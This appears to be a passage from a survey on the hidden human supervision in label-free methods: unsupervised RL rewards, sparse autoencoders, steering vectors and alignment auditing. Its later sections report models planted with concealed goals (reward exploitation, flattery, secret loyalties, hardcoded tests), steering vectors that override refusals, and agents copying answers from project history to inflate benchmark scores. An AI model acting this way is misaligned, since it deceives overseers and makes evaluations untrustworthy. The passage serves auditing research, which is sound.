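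The result depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and wrong rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested test-time reinforcement learning on ten models and found strong gains for the Qwen models but often none for the others. Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for several Llama and Mistral models, including a rise from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500 for Llama 3.1 8B. They warn that the method is sensitive to settings, which differed between the two studies, so neither result refutes the other. But a gain on a Qwen model alone is weak evidence that a new reward works.

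### Existing habits

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training with rewards assigned by coin flip raised the share of solutions with code to about 95%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

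The habit is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing code, the box reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

A coin flip rewards good and bad responses equally often, so it is less obvious how it can strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

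Several other interventions that have nothing to do with correct answers also raise Qwen scores. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from an irrelevant prompt. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang examines an earlier finding that raising entropy, the opposite of what Agarwal and colleagues did, improved a smaller Qwen model by 27.4%. These results suggest that before these interventions, the models were scoring well below what they could do, so almost any change had a good chance of helping.

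Rewarding a model for short answers can be enough to raise its scores. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared five rewards, one of which was only a penalty on length. That penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average over six tests from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly more than training with correct answers (62.6%). Before training, the model may have been running out of space before it reached an answer. It started at 7.7% on AIME 2024 with its long "thinking" mode on, whereas Zuo and colleagues measured 26.9% with that mode off.

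### The dispute over memorised problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead explains the Qwen results by proposing that the models had seen the test problems during earlier training, so a meaningless reward might bring back memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of a model responsible for this, but it counts a question as memorised whenever the model's answer changes from wrong to right during training. That change could also happen because the model started writing code or finishing its answers, so the criterion assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

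Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit the memorisation explanation. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its AIME 2024 score by about 10 points, and so did rewarding it for wrong answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 questions, though, so a 10-point gain amounts to three questions.

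One reply, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies random rewards, is that none of its training datasets appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This assumes the list is complete, and it addresses the training problems more than the test problems. A stronger reply comes from *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text with test material removed. Lowering the model's entropy on a single unlabelled problem for about ten steps still improved it substantially.

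Zhang and colleagues tested their models on AIME 2026, which was released after all of the models. With the length penalty, Qwen3-8B rose from 9.2% to 36.7%, about the same as when it was trained with correct answers. Memorised test answers can't explain that gain, so methods that don't use correct answers can improve models on problems they have never seen. Memorisation may well have inflated the Qwen2.5 results on older tests, though.

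### The supervision that remains

People selected the training problems before any of these methods began. MATH and the other large problem sets come with answer keys, so somebody had checked that each problem has an answer a program can compare. A method that ignores the key still trains on those selected problems. If a question were badly posed or had several good answers, a vote would reward whichever answer came up most often.

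Voting also needs a program that can extract the final answer and recognise when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but Agarwal and colleagues couldn't use voting for programming tasks, where two correct programs may look quite different. Entropy and self-certainty don't need such a program. All the methods still benefit from instructions about how to format an answer, and the box reward shows that following such instructions can raise scores by many points.

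The largest contribution probably comes from the models' earlier training. Qwen2.5-Math is a specialised mathematics model, and Shao and colleagues think its training data included many worked solutions that used code. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models, which had been through extensive post-training, improved a great deal, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse from the start with every unsupervised reward. Zuo and colleagues saw a similar pattern across difficulty levels. Their method raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 45 points on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale but by only 17 points on the hardest fifth, where people are least likely to have answers.

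Researchers also use correct answers to decide when to stop training. Agarwal and colleagues stopped according to results on a validation set, a set of questions with known answers kept aside for such choices, which can be much smaller than a training set. Zhang and colleagues saved the model at its peak validation accuracy, because every unsupervised reward they tried eventually made it worse. They counted a run as a collapse only if it declined from the beginning, so a run that improved briefly and then got much worse could still appear in their results as a success.

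### Rise and collapse

He et al. studied the decline mainly with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and about 17,000 problems. At first, majority voting worked about as well as training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model gave the same wrong answers more and more consistently. They varied four settings across five rewards, and accuracy nearly always rose and then fell. With the most stable combination they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

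The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, answers became too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

Training for 600 steps was stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The model soon settled on wrong answers to all of them, but its scores on two separate contests still improved. They conclude that training on a small test set is fairly safe. The experiment is also further evidence that a model can improve on other problems without correct labels for the ones it trains on.

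In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains why training on more problems can cause collapse. The problems share the model's parameters, so strengthening an answer to one slightly shifts the answers to the rest. With enough problems, a small shift in a common direction reinforces itself, and the model may collapse into giving the same answer to everything. In Ding's mathematical model, the number of problems needed for collapse is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the connection between problems, so halving λ raises that number about fourfold. In a small language model, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

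### Predicting collapse without labels

In Ding's account, collapse becomes more likely with more training problems and with higher entropy in the base model, and a model that starts out confident doesn't collapse. The number of problems and the base model's entropy could therefore serve as warning signs that need no answer key. However, a confident model can still be wrong, so the absence of collapse doesn't show that its answers are improving.

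He and colleagues propose using collapse as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the number of training steps before "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth as much computation as that training. The seven values form two clusters, from 14 to 22 steps and from 112 to 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between the two groups.

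They describe this indicator as needing no ground-truth labels, and training the model until it collapses does not use any. But they define reward accuracy as the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give, so finding the step requires the key. Someone without a key could look for other signs, such as the model giving every problem the same answer. The reward alone would not be a reliable sign, because it also approached its maximum in the stable run with 32 problems. By the time a collapse is obvious, the model is well past its peak performance.

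### Checking answers from outside

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that one kind of voting error can't generally be found or corrected without external supervision. Several proposed remedies bring in outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. Instead of an answer key, this requires someone to know which tool can test an answer, and people may know that even for problems they can't solve.

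*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds correct labels for selected problems. In one experiment, the researchers used the true answers to nearly eliminate the influence of wrong votes. This greatly reduced collapse and, for most models, worked about as well as training with correct answers for every problem. The correct votes were therefore useful training data, but the researchers needed the true answers to identify them.

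He et al. had the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and used these checks as the reward. Checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and this reward led to higher accuracy than an entropy reward. The base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts, and the researchers identified the better prompt by scoring the results against the correct answers.

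## Finding features and behaviours without naming them first

All the methods so far begin with a target that someone has named, such as a true statement, a harmless reply or a correct solution. Nobody can name an unknown failure in advance, so some researchers search first and then work out what they have found. They look for recurring patterns in a model's activations, small internal changes that greatly alter its behaviour, or actions that one model takes and others don't.

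### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder gives every direction a strength, which is zero for most of them. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to make a copy of the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss small:

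loss = (distance between activation and copy)² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), the penalty is the number of directions with a strength above zero. A count is hard to train on because it changes in jumps, so the simplest SAEs, such as the one in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), penalise the size of the strengths instead.

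Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the list of directions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions reproduce the activation exactly, and so does a strength of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone. Using the single direction gives a lower penalty under both versions, since the count is 1 instead of 2 and the sum is 5 instead of 7.

A learned feature is one of these directions, together with the encoder's rule for its strength. If activations near (3, 4) occur mainly when a text mentions cooking, then (0.6, 0.8) is a cooking feature, but the SAE identifies it only by an index number. Someone who had never heard of deception would train an SAE the same way as someone looking for it, so the objective involves no supervision. The choice of training text can involve some, because training doesn't reward an SAE for learning a feature for something absent from the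 text.

### One feature from discovery to use

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features. One task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". From an SAE with about 131,000 features, they kept the eight whose average strength differed most between labelled sentences with and without the phrase.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature. Researchers usually get such descriptions by showing a model the texts on which a feature is strongest and asking what they have in common. OpenAI's o1 ranked the eight descriptions by relevance to the task, putting "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature for objects used in scientific experiments last. The method therefore used labels to select the candidates and two post-trained models to interpret and rank them.

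The top feature alone reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was strongest on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French one. The description "mentions of living rooms" was therefore too broad, and the researchers needed a labelled French test to find the error.

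Other descriptions were wrong. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. In another task, distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's, a feature scored 0.82 and responded mainly to punctuation. Its description led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature chosen using the labels was unrelated to the intended difference, and a person had to recognise that.

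Safety researchers choose features in much the same way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that feature 10 was the most effective for steering a model towards misaligned behaviour. Ranking features by that effect requires a measure of misalignment. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature after looking at the training documents on which it was strongest, many of them quotations from morally dubious characters, and at what the model wrote when they activated it artificially. The SAE supplied the direction, but people who already knew what sort of behaviour they were investigating ranked and named it.

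*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that researchers usually pick features by how closely their strength tracks a behaviour, but that changing a higher-scoring feature doesn't necessarily change the behaviour more. Zou and colleagues had found the same gap between correlation and effect with directions built from chosen pairs.

### A comparison with ordinary probes

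If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should be good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are few or faulty. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. For each SAE probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and learned a weight for each feature. They compared these probes with five standard methods that work directly on activations.

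For most of the tests, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score, so that test scores don't influence the choice. They then compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: up to 1,024 training examples | Best on validation data for 14 of 113 tasks; average test score slightly lower |
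| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No average gain over an ordinary probe |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets, some of them translated | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

SAE probes lost some of their apparent advantage when the ordinary probes improved. On 19.6% of datasets, SAE probes that used every word of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last word. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every word.

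*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found a similar gap on artificial data, where the researchers knew which features an SAE should find because they had built them in. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.974 for supervised probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap therefore doesn't come only from noisy datasets or ambiguous concepts.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. Probing starts with a concept that somebody has named and labelled examples of, whereas discovery is meant to find the concept, so an ordinary probe can't compete because there is nothing to train it on. The paper is right that the comparison leaves discovery out. But the living-room feature missed French even though people knew exactly what it ought to detect, and a feature for an unknown concept could have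 the same kind of gap with no labelled test to reveal it.

One result does favour discovery, because a feature exposed errors that it had not been trained to find. The feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels of CoLA, a grammar dataset. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample to be mislabelled. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than probes trained on all the labels. The comparison somewhat favours the feature, because those probes had learned to reproduce the faulty labels. An ordinary probe could also be used to find the errors.

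### Features that only one model has

Comparing two models can reduce the number of features that someone has to read. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one list of features for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides this list into three parts: features only model A can use, features only model B can use, and shared features. Without this division, training favours shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations.

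They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations, half from general web text and half from conversations with chatbots. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that only Qwen had, and one for American exceptionalism that only Llama had. Strengthening the Communist Party feature in Qwen increased censorship and pro-government answers, and weakening it reduced them, so the feature has a causal effect on behaviour. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

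The crosscoder was not told to look for politics, but people still chose which features to report. It had about 131,000 features, with 5% reserved for single models, leaving thousands of candidates. People used automatic descriptions to interpret these and select the ones worth reporting. The three examples were also easy to recognise because people already knew that models from different countries differ on political subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that this kind of comparison could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release. That is still a hypothesis, and somebody would have had to notice a sycophancy feature among many harmless differences.

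### Steering vectors without a chosen contrast

SAEs describe what commonly happens inside a model. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, wanted to find things a model could do but normally doesn't. Their method adds a vector v to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations at a later layer change. In its simplest form, training looks for the v that makes this sum as large as possible:

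change = sum over positions of (distance between later activations with and without v)²

The length of v stays fixed, since otherwise training could increase the change just by making v longer. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the researcher can make each new one at right angles to the earlier ones. The reasoning is that a small push with an unusually large effect must be acting on something the model uses. Random vectors of the same length usually change only the wording of the model's answer.

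If v is too short, nothing happens, and if it is too long, the model writes gibberish. Finding a good length means reading the output, but only for fluency, which someone could judge without knowing what behaviour to expect.

Reading outputs for behaviour is harder. In the main experiment, the vectors came from a single prompt, a dangerous request that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the 32 vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, and the post singles out four as interesting. Two overrode the refusal, and two made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game. One of the fantasy-game vectors also worked on other prompts. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft.

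No one had written a contrast pair for Minecraft, or had any reason to. The overridden refusals were easier to anticipate, because Mack and Turner chose a prompt that the model would refuse, and a large change from a refusal is likely to include compliance. Their choice of prompt narrowed the search to a failure that safety researchers already worry about.

In another experiment, a vector trained on one arithmetic question made a small base model write out its reasoning, and its accuracy on similar questions rose from 11% to 63%. This is strong evidence that the method can find an unused ability, although measuring the improvement required correct answers. The method also detected some backdoors, like those in the sleeper agents, without using the trigger, but it failed on subtler ones. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* used a related objective to train 20 small add-ons to a model,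 and five gave interpretable directions that could steer the model. Reading 20 or 32 results is easy enough, but the work grows with each prompt someone chooses to try.

### Blind audits

Researchers can test searches like these by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with four teams. They trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage, then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that study succeeded. The study's techniques include making the model write the user's next message, which may reveal something it hides when writing as the assistant.

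A human team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, which could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent won 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and pooling the findings of many raised the figure to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one example, an agent used the tools to find signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

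In a much broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour in with either sample conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two kinds of further training to stop the model from confessing, which produced 56 models.

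The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that somebody had deliberately inserted one specific misaligned behaviour, and it was given a list of things that didn't count, such as ordinary refusals and garbled text. After investigating, it could make ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them matched. Every version of the agent had ordinary chat, and most had one other tool.

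| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. No tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points on the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession.

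SAEs helped little overall, but they made a large difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8 of 16, after seeing features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask the model about AI policy. This example is weaker evidence because Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

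People also influenced which features the agent could see. The raw SAE output was too long and noisy, so Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model filter it. They told it to keep concrete topics, surprising patterns, and features about goals or strategic behaviour, and to reject generic features, including those about the assistant's communication style. This filter makes sense for finding a secret loyalty, but it could easily remove the evidence of flattery, or of another planted behaviour in which the model gets peppier as a conversation goes on.

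Agents sometimes failed to identify a behaviour even when they had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The agents saw SAE features about the input and output formats of programming contests but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For the peppy model, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

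*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a way to avoid much of this searching. Fine-tuning a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and replies made planted behaviours appear without the trigger and without data that closely resembled the behaviour. The researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

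### A loophole that nobody had reported

All the behaviours in these audits were known to somebody. The best evidence from 2026 of finding one that wasn't comes from Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, who compared what different AI agents do on the same tasks. Their tool, Hodoscope, has a language model summarise each action in two short lines, without details of the particular project. It then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. For each point on the map it calculates

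difference = density of one agent's actions − average density of the other agents' actions

and colours the areas where the difference is large. A person opens a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong.

They applied it to Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. One cluster of actions came almost entirely from the model MiniMax-M2.5. In it, the agent browsed the project's saved history, found the version from before the removal, and copied the original code. The organisers had forgotten to delete the history. After they deleted it, the scores of five models fell.

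| Model | Score with history | Score without history |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

The drop confirms the discovery without relying on anyone's opinion of the actions. The work also needed little supervision. Zhong and colleagues had adjusted the summarising prompt using ordinary, honest actions from a different benchmark, and changed nothing for Commit0. They needed less than ten minutes of reading.

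But the behaviour was new only for this benchmark. Agents had already copied answers from project histories on SWE-bench, another programming test, so a reviewer who knew that case would recognise this one at once. The copying was also so common that a person reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions in random order would have reached the first case after about six actions, compared with one using Hodoscope. The tool made a larger difference on a benchmark of impossible tasks, where it reduced the number of actions from 91 to four.

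People also choose what to compare. If every model had copied the code equally often, there would have been no difference for the colours to show. An action that occurs only once or twice may not form a visible cluster.

### Recognising a problem instead of specifying it

In these methods, most of the supervision has moved from training to interpretation. A person no longer has to say in advance what the search should find, but has to look at the results and decide which ones matter. This helps when a problem is obvious once somebody sees it. Few people would have thought to write a rule about the history of Commit0, but they needed only a few examples to see that copying the answer was cheating.

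Zhong and colleagues also tested what happens when the reader lacks the relevant idea. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 a SWE-bench agent's action that retrieved the answer from the project's history, and it labelled the action a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. The auditing agents that saw programming-contest features and didn't think of hardcoded tests failed similarly. Better models may do better, but an interpretation produced by a model still depends on the human input that went into that model's post-training.

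Interpretation is also harder to check than a label. Two people can label the same message and compare their answers, but if nobody finds a feature interesting, nothing records whether they were wrong to ignore it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in search of unspecified problems, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that a person had to review. The three misses could be counted only because the behaviours were planted, so the same check isn't possible on an ordinary model, where nobody has a list of the problems to be found.

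The advantage is therefore greatest where a suspicion leads to a test that doesn't depend on the reader's judgment, as when Commit0's organisers deleted the history and reran the agents. It is smallest where each action looks harmless on its own. The sender who uses automatic replies to learn which offices will be empty might well produce a distinct cluster of polite emails, but a reviewer would still have to wonder why anyone was sending them.

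## Comparing the cases and measuring the supervision

Each row of this table describes a method as its main papers used it, and each column is an entry point for supervision. A dash means that little or no supervision entered there.

| Method | Earlier training | Examples and balance | Wording | Contrast pairs | Rules or principles | Layers and settings | Orientation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
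| CCS | Labelled tasks, for several models | Answers balanced using labels | 8–13 human-written prompts per dataset | "Yes" and "No" versions of each question | A statement and its negation can't both be true | Mostly defaults and unsupervised loss | Higher of two test accuracies | Labelled test sets |
| Contrastive directions | Human examples and preferences, for chat models | Existing datasets or model-written examples | Template or instruction naming the concept | Opposed instructions, or random pairs | – | Small labelled sets | Small labelled sets | Benchmark answers |
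| Constitutional AI | Human judgments of helpfulness | 42,496 human-written prompts meant to draw out harm | Worked critiques and comparisons | – | 32 principles | Researchers' reading of outputs | The word "harmful" | Crowdworkers' comparisons |
| ICM | Pre-training text | Benchmark items; one male author per blog pair | Sentence naming the target | Each comparison in both orders | Contradiction rules; answer key used for grouping on TruthfulQA | Defaults probably tuned on known answers | The words "true" and "false" | Golden labels; a reward model |
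| Vote or confidence rewards | Mathematics data or heavy post-training, in the best cases | Problems with checkable answers | Answer format | – | Program that matches equal answers (votes only) | Stopping point chosen with known answers | – | Answer keys |
| Sparse autoencoders | Post-trained models that describe features | Choice of training text | Instructions for describing features | – | – | Labelled examples that select features | A reader's interpretation | Labelled tests |

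Methods described as label-free usually need no labels for their central step. CCS trains its probe, ICM searches for labels, and an SAE learns its features, all without a recorded answer for any example. Labels tend to enter before that step, when someone prepares the examples, or afterward, when someone picks a layer, a feature or a stopping point.

CCS, contrastive directions, Constitutional AI and ICM also depend on a target that somebody has put into words. In Constitutional AI and ICM, those words also determine the orientation, so nobody needs a labelled example to tell which side means "harmless" or "true". SAEs are the main exception because nobody has to name a target before training, but people then need labels or their own judgment to pick the features that matter.

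Some individual experiments used much less supervision than their row suggests. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe needed only one yes-or-no question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and a decision about which answer was bad.

A simpler classification would miss most of this. The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* sorts eight probe algorithms by whether they use true-or-false labels and whether they use grouped data, such as the possible answers to one question. Those two properties describe how an algorithm trains a probe, but not how somebody chose the layer or the prompt. The table above is more detailed, but it shows only where supervision enters and doesn't measure how much there is.

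### Counting the bits in a selection

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of a model's 32 layers with each of nine prompts, considers both orientations, and keeps the version that scores best against an answer key. She has 2 × 32 × 9 = 576 versions to choose from. The key affects the result only by determining which one she keeps, so the information that passes from the labels into the probe is at most

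log₂(576) = log₂(2) + log₂(32) + log₂(9) = 1 + 5 + 3.2 = 9.2 bits.

Ten yes-or-no labels could provide as much information. The limit is the same whether the key has 50 answers or 50,000, although a longer key makes the choice more reliable. The actual amount is lower if the choice was predictable, for example because middle layers nearly always perform best.

Nine bits of supervision can still change accuracy a lot. The single bit for orientation can turn a probe that is 5% accurate into one that is 95% accurate. The other 8.2 bits select one of 288 combinations of layer and prompt. Suppose that, with the right orientation, these combinations have an average accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If their accuracies vary independently and follow a bell curve, the best combination will be about 74% accurate.

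Selection can also raise a score through luck. If all 288 probes were guessing, the best score on 400 test questions, in the better of two orientations, would be about 58%. Unlike the 14-point gain in the previous example, this eight-point gain over chance would disappear on new questions. A small number of bits limits the gain from luck, because 576 versions (288 probes in two orientations) can't fit many arbitrary labels. It doesn't limit the real gain in the same way, since one of the versions may be very good.

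Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured such a gain for ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a language model on 32 labelled examples per task. ADAPET's developers had used extra labelled examples to choose its settings. Perez and his co-authors tried four values for each of two settings, so choosing one of the 16 combinations supplied at most four bits per task. Over eight tasks, the average combination scored 73.9 and the best 77.2. Combinations chosen using only the 32 examples scored 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the selection rule. Two earlier methods had scored 74.1 and 76.8, so those few bits determined whether ADAPET appeared to improve on them.

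The calculation requires a complete list of the versions somebody tried, which papers rarely provide. Perez and colleagues doubt that researchers designed some sophisticated methods without any validation examples, even where the papers report using none to choose the settings. CLIP is an image model known for classifying pictures without task-specific training. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that its developers had tuned its prompts and category names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers reported a 5% gain in accuracy from tuning the prompts.

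### Label equivalents

There is no obvious way to count the bits in a freely written sentence, because the writer didn't choose it from a list. An alternative is to measure the sentence's effect by finding how many labelled examples would improve accuracy as much.

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in two ways to measure how much labelled data a prompt can replace. In one version, a new classifier on top of the model learned the task only from labelled examples. In the other, the text came with a prompt, such as a question about a passage, and the model learned to fill in a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on increasing amounts of data, from ten examples to the full dataset, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples.

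If the prompted version reaches 70% with 100 examples and the other version needs 400, the prompt is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. Le Scao and Rush averaged this horizontal distance over the range of accuracies that both versions reached:

value of prompt = (area between the two curves) / (height of the shared range)

They also tried prompts that replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn from the examples that, say, "Tom" meant yes.

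| Task | Value of full prompt (examples) | Value with random names as answers (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE: similar to MNLI, with far less data | 282 | −122 |
| CB: similar to MNLI, with only 250 examples | 90 | 12 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | −424 | −70 |

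On MNLI, which has almost 400,000 examples, the model had enough data to learn what the names meant, and the rest of the prompt still helped. On CB, nearly all the benefit came from meaningful answer words, and on WiC the prompt made results worse.

MNLI has three possible answers, so 3,500 labels can carry about 5,500 bits. One short prompt was as useful as all of those labels, presumably because much of what the classifier learned from them was which task it was doing, which a person can convey more efficiently in a sentence.

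The figures come from the best-performing prompt for each task, and Perez and colleagues argue that prompts seem to be worth many examples partly because researchers have used many examples to tune them. Choosing the best prompt may not have inflated these results much, since Le Scao and Rush found that results mostly varied less between prompts than between runs with the same prompt. On BoolQ, though, one prompt did better than the others when there were few examples.

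A label equivalent also depends on the model. In the reward-model experiments of Wen and colleagues, 5,000 labels made by ICM were worth between 512 and 5,000 human labels with Claude 4 Sonnet, but slightly more than 5,000 with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM used the same kind of human input in both cases. Label equivalents therefore measure how much an input helps a particular model, not how much a person had to know to supply it.

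### Removal tests and baselines

The random names are an example of a removal test, in which a researcher removes one input, or replaces it with something uninformative, and reruns the method. Roger's random probes removed the training step of CCS, random labels in a prompt replaced the correct answers, and coin-flip rewards replaced the answer key. Much of the performance remained in all three cases, so that part must have come from somewhere else.

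An input can be important even if removing it barely lowers performance, because another input may supply the same information. Suppose a prompt includes the question "Is this statement true?" and the answer choices "true" and "false". Deleting the question might change little because the answer choices still name the target, and replacing the choices with "A" and "B" might change little because the question still names it. Only a test that removes both would show how much the method depends on having the target named, so researchers need to remove inputs together as well as one at a time.

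Baselines need the same care. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, studied methods that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They gave 1,000 tuning trials to each method and to a baseline that used only the labelled images. An earlier paper had reported that one of the methods reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the new comparison, the same method reduced it from 20.26% to 16.37%. The two studies used different networks, so tuning may not explain the whole difference, but the unlabelled data helped much less when the baseline was stronger.

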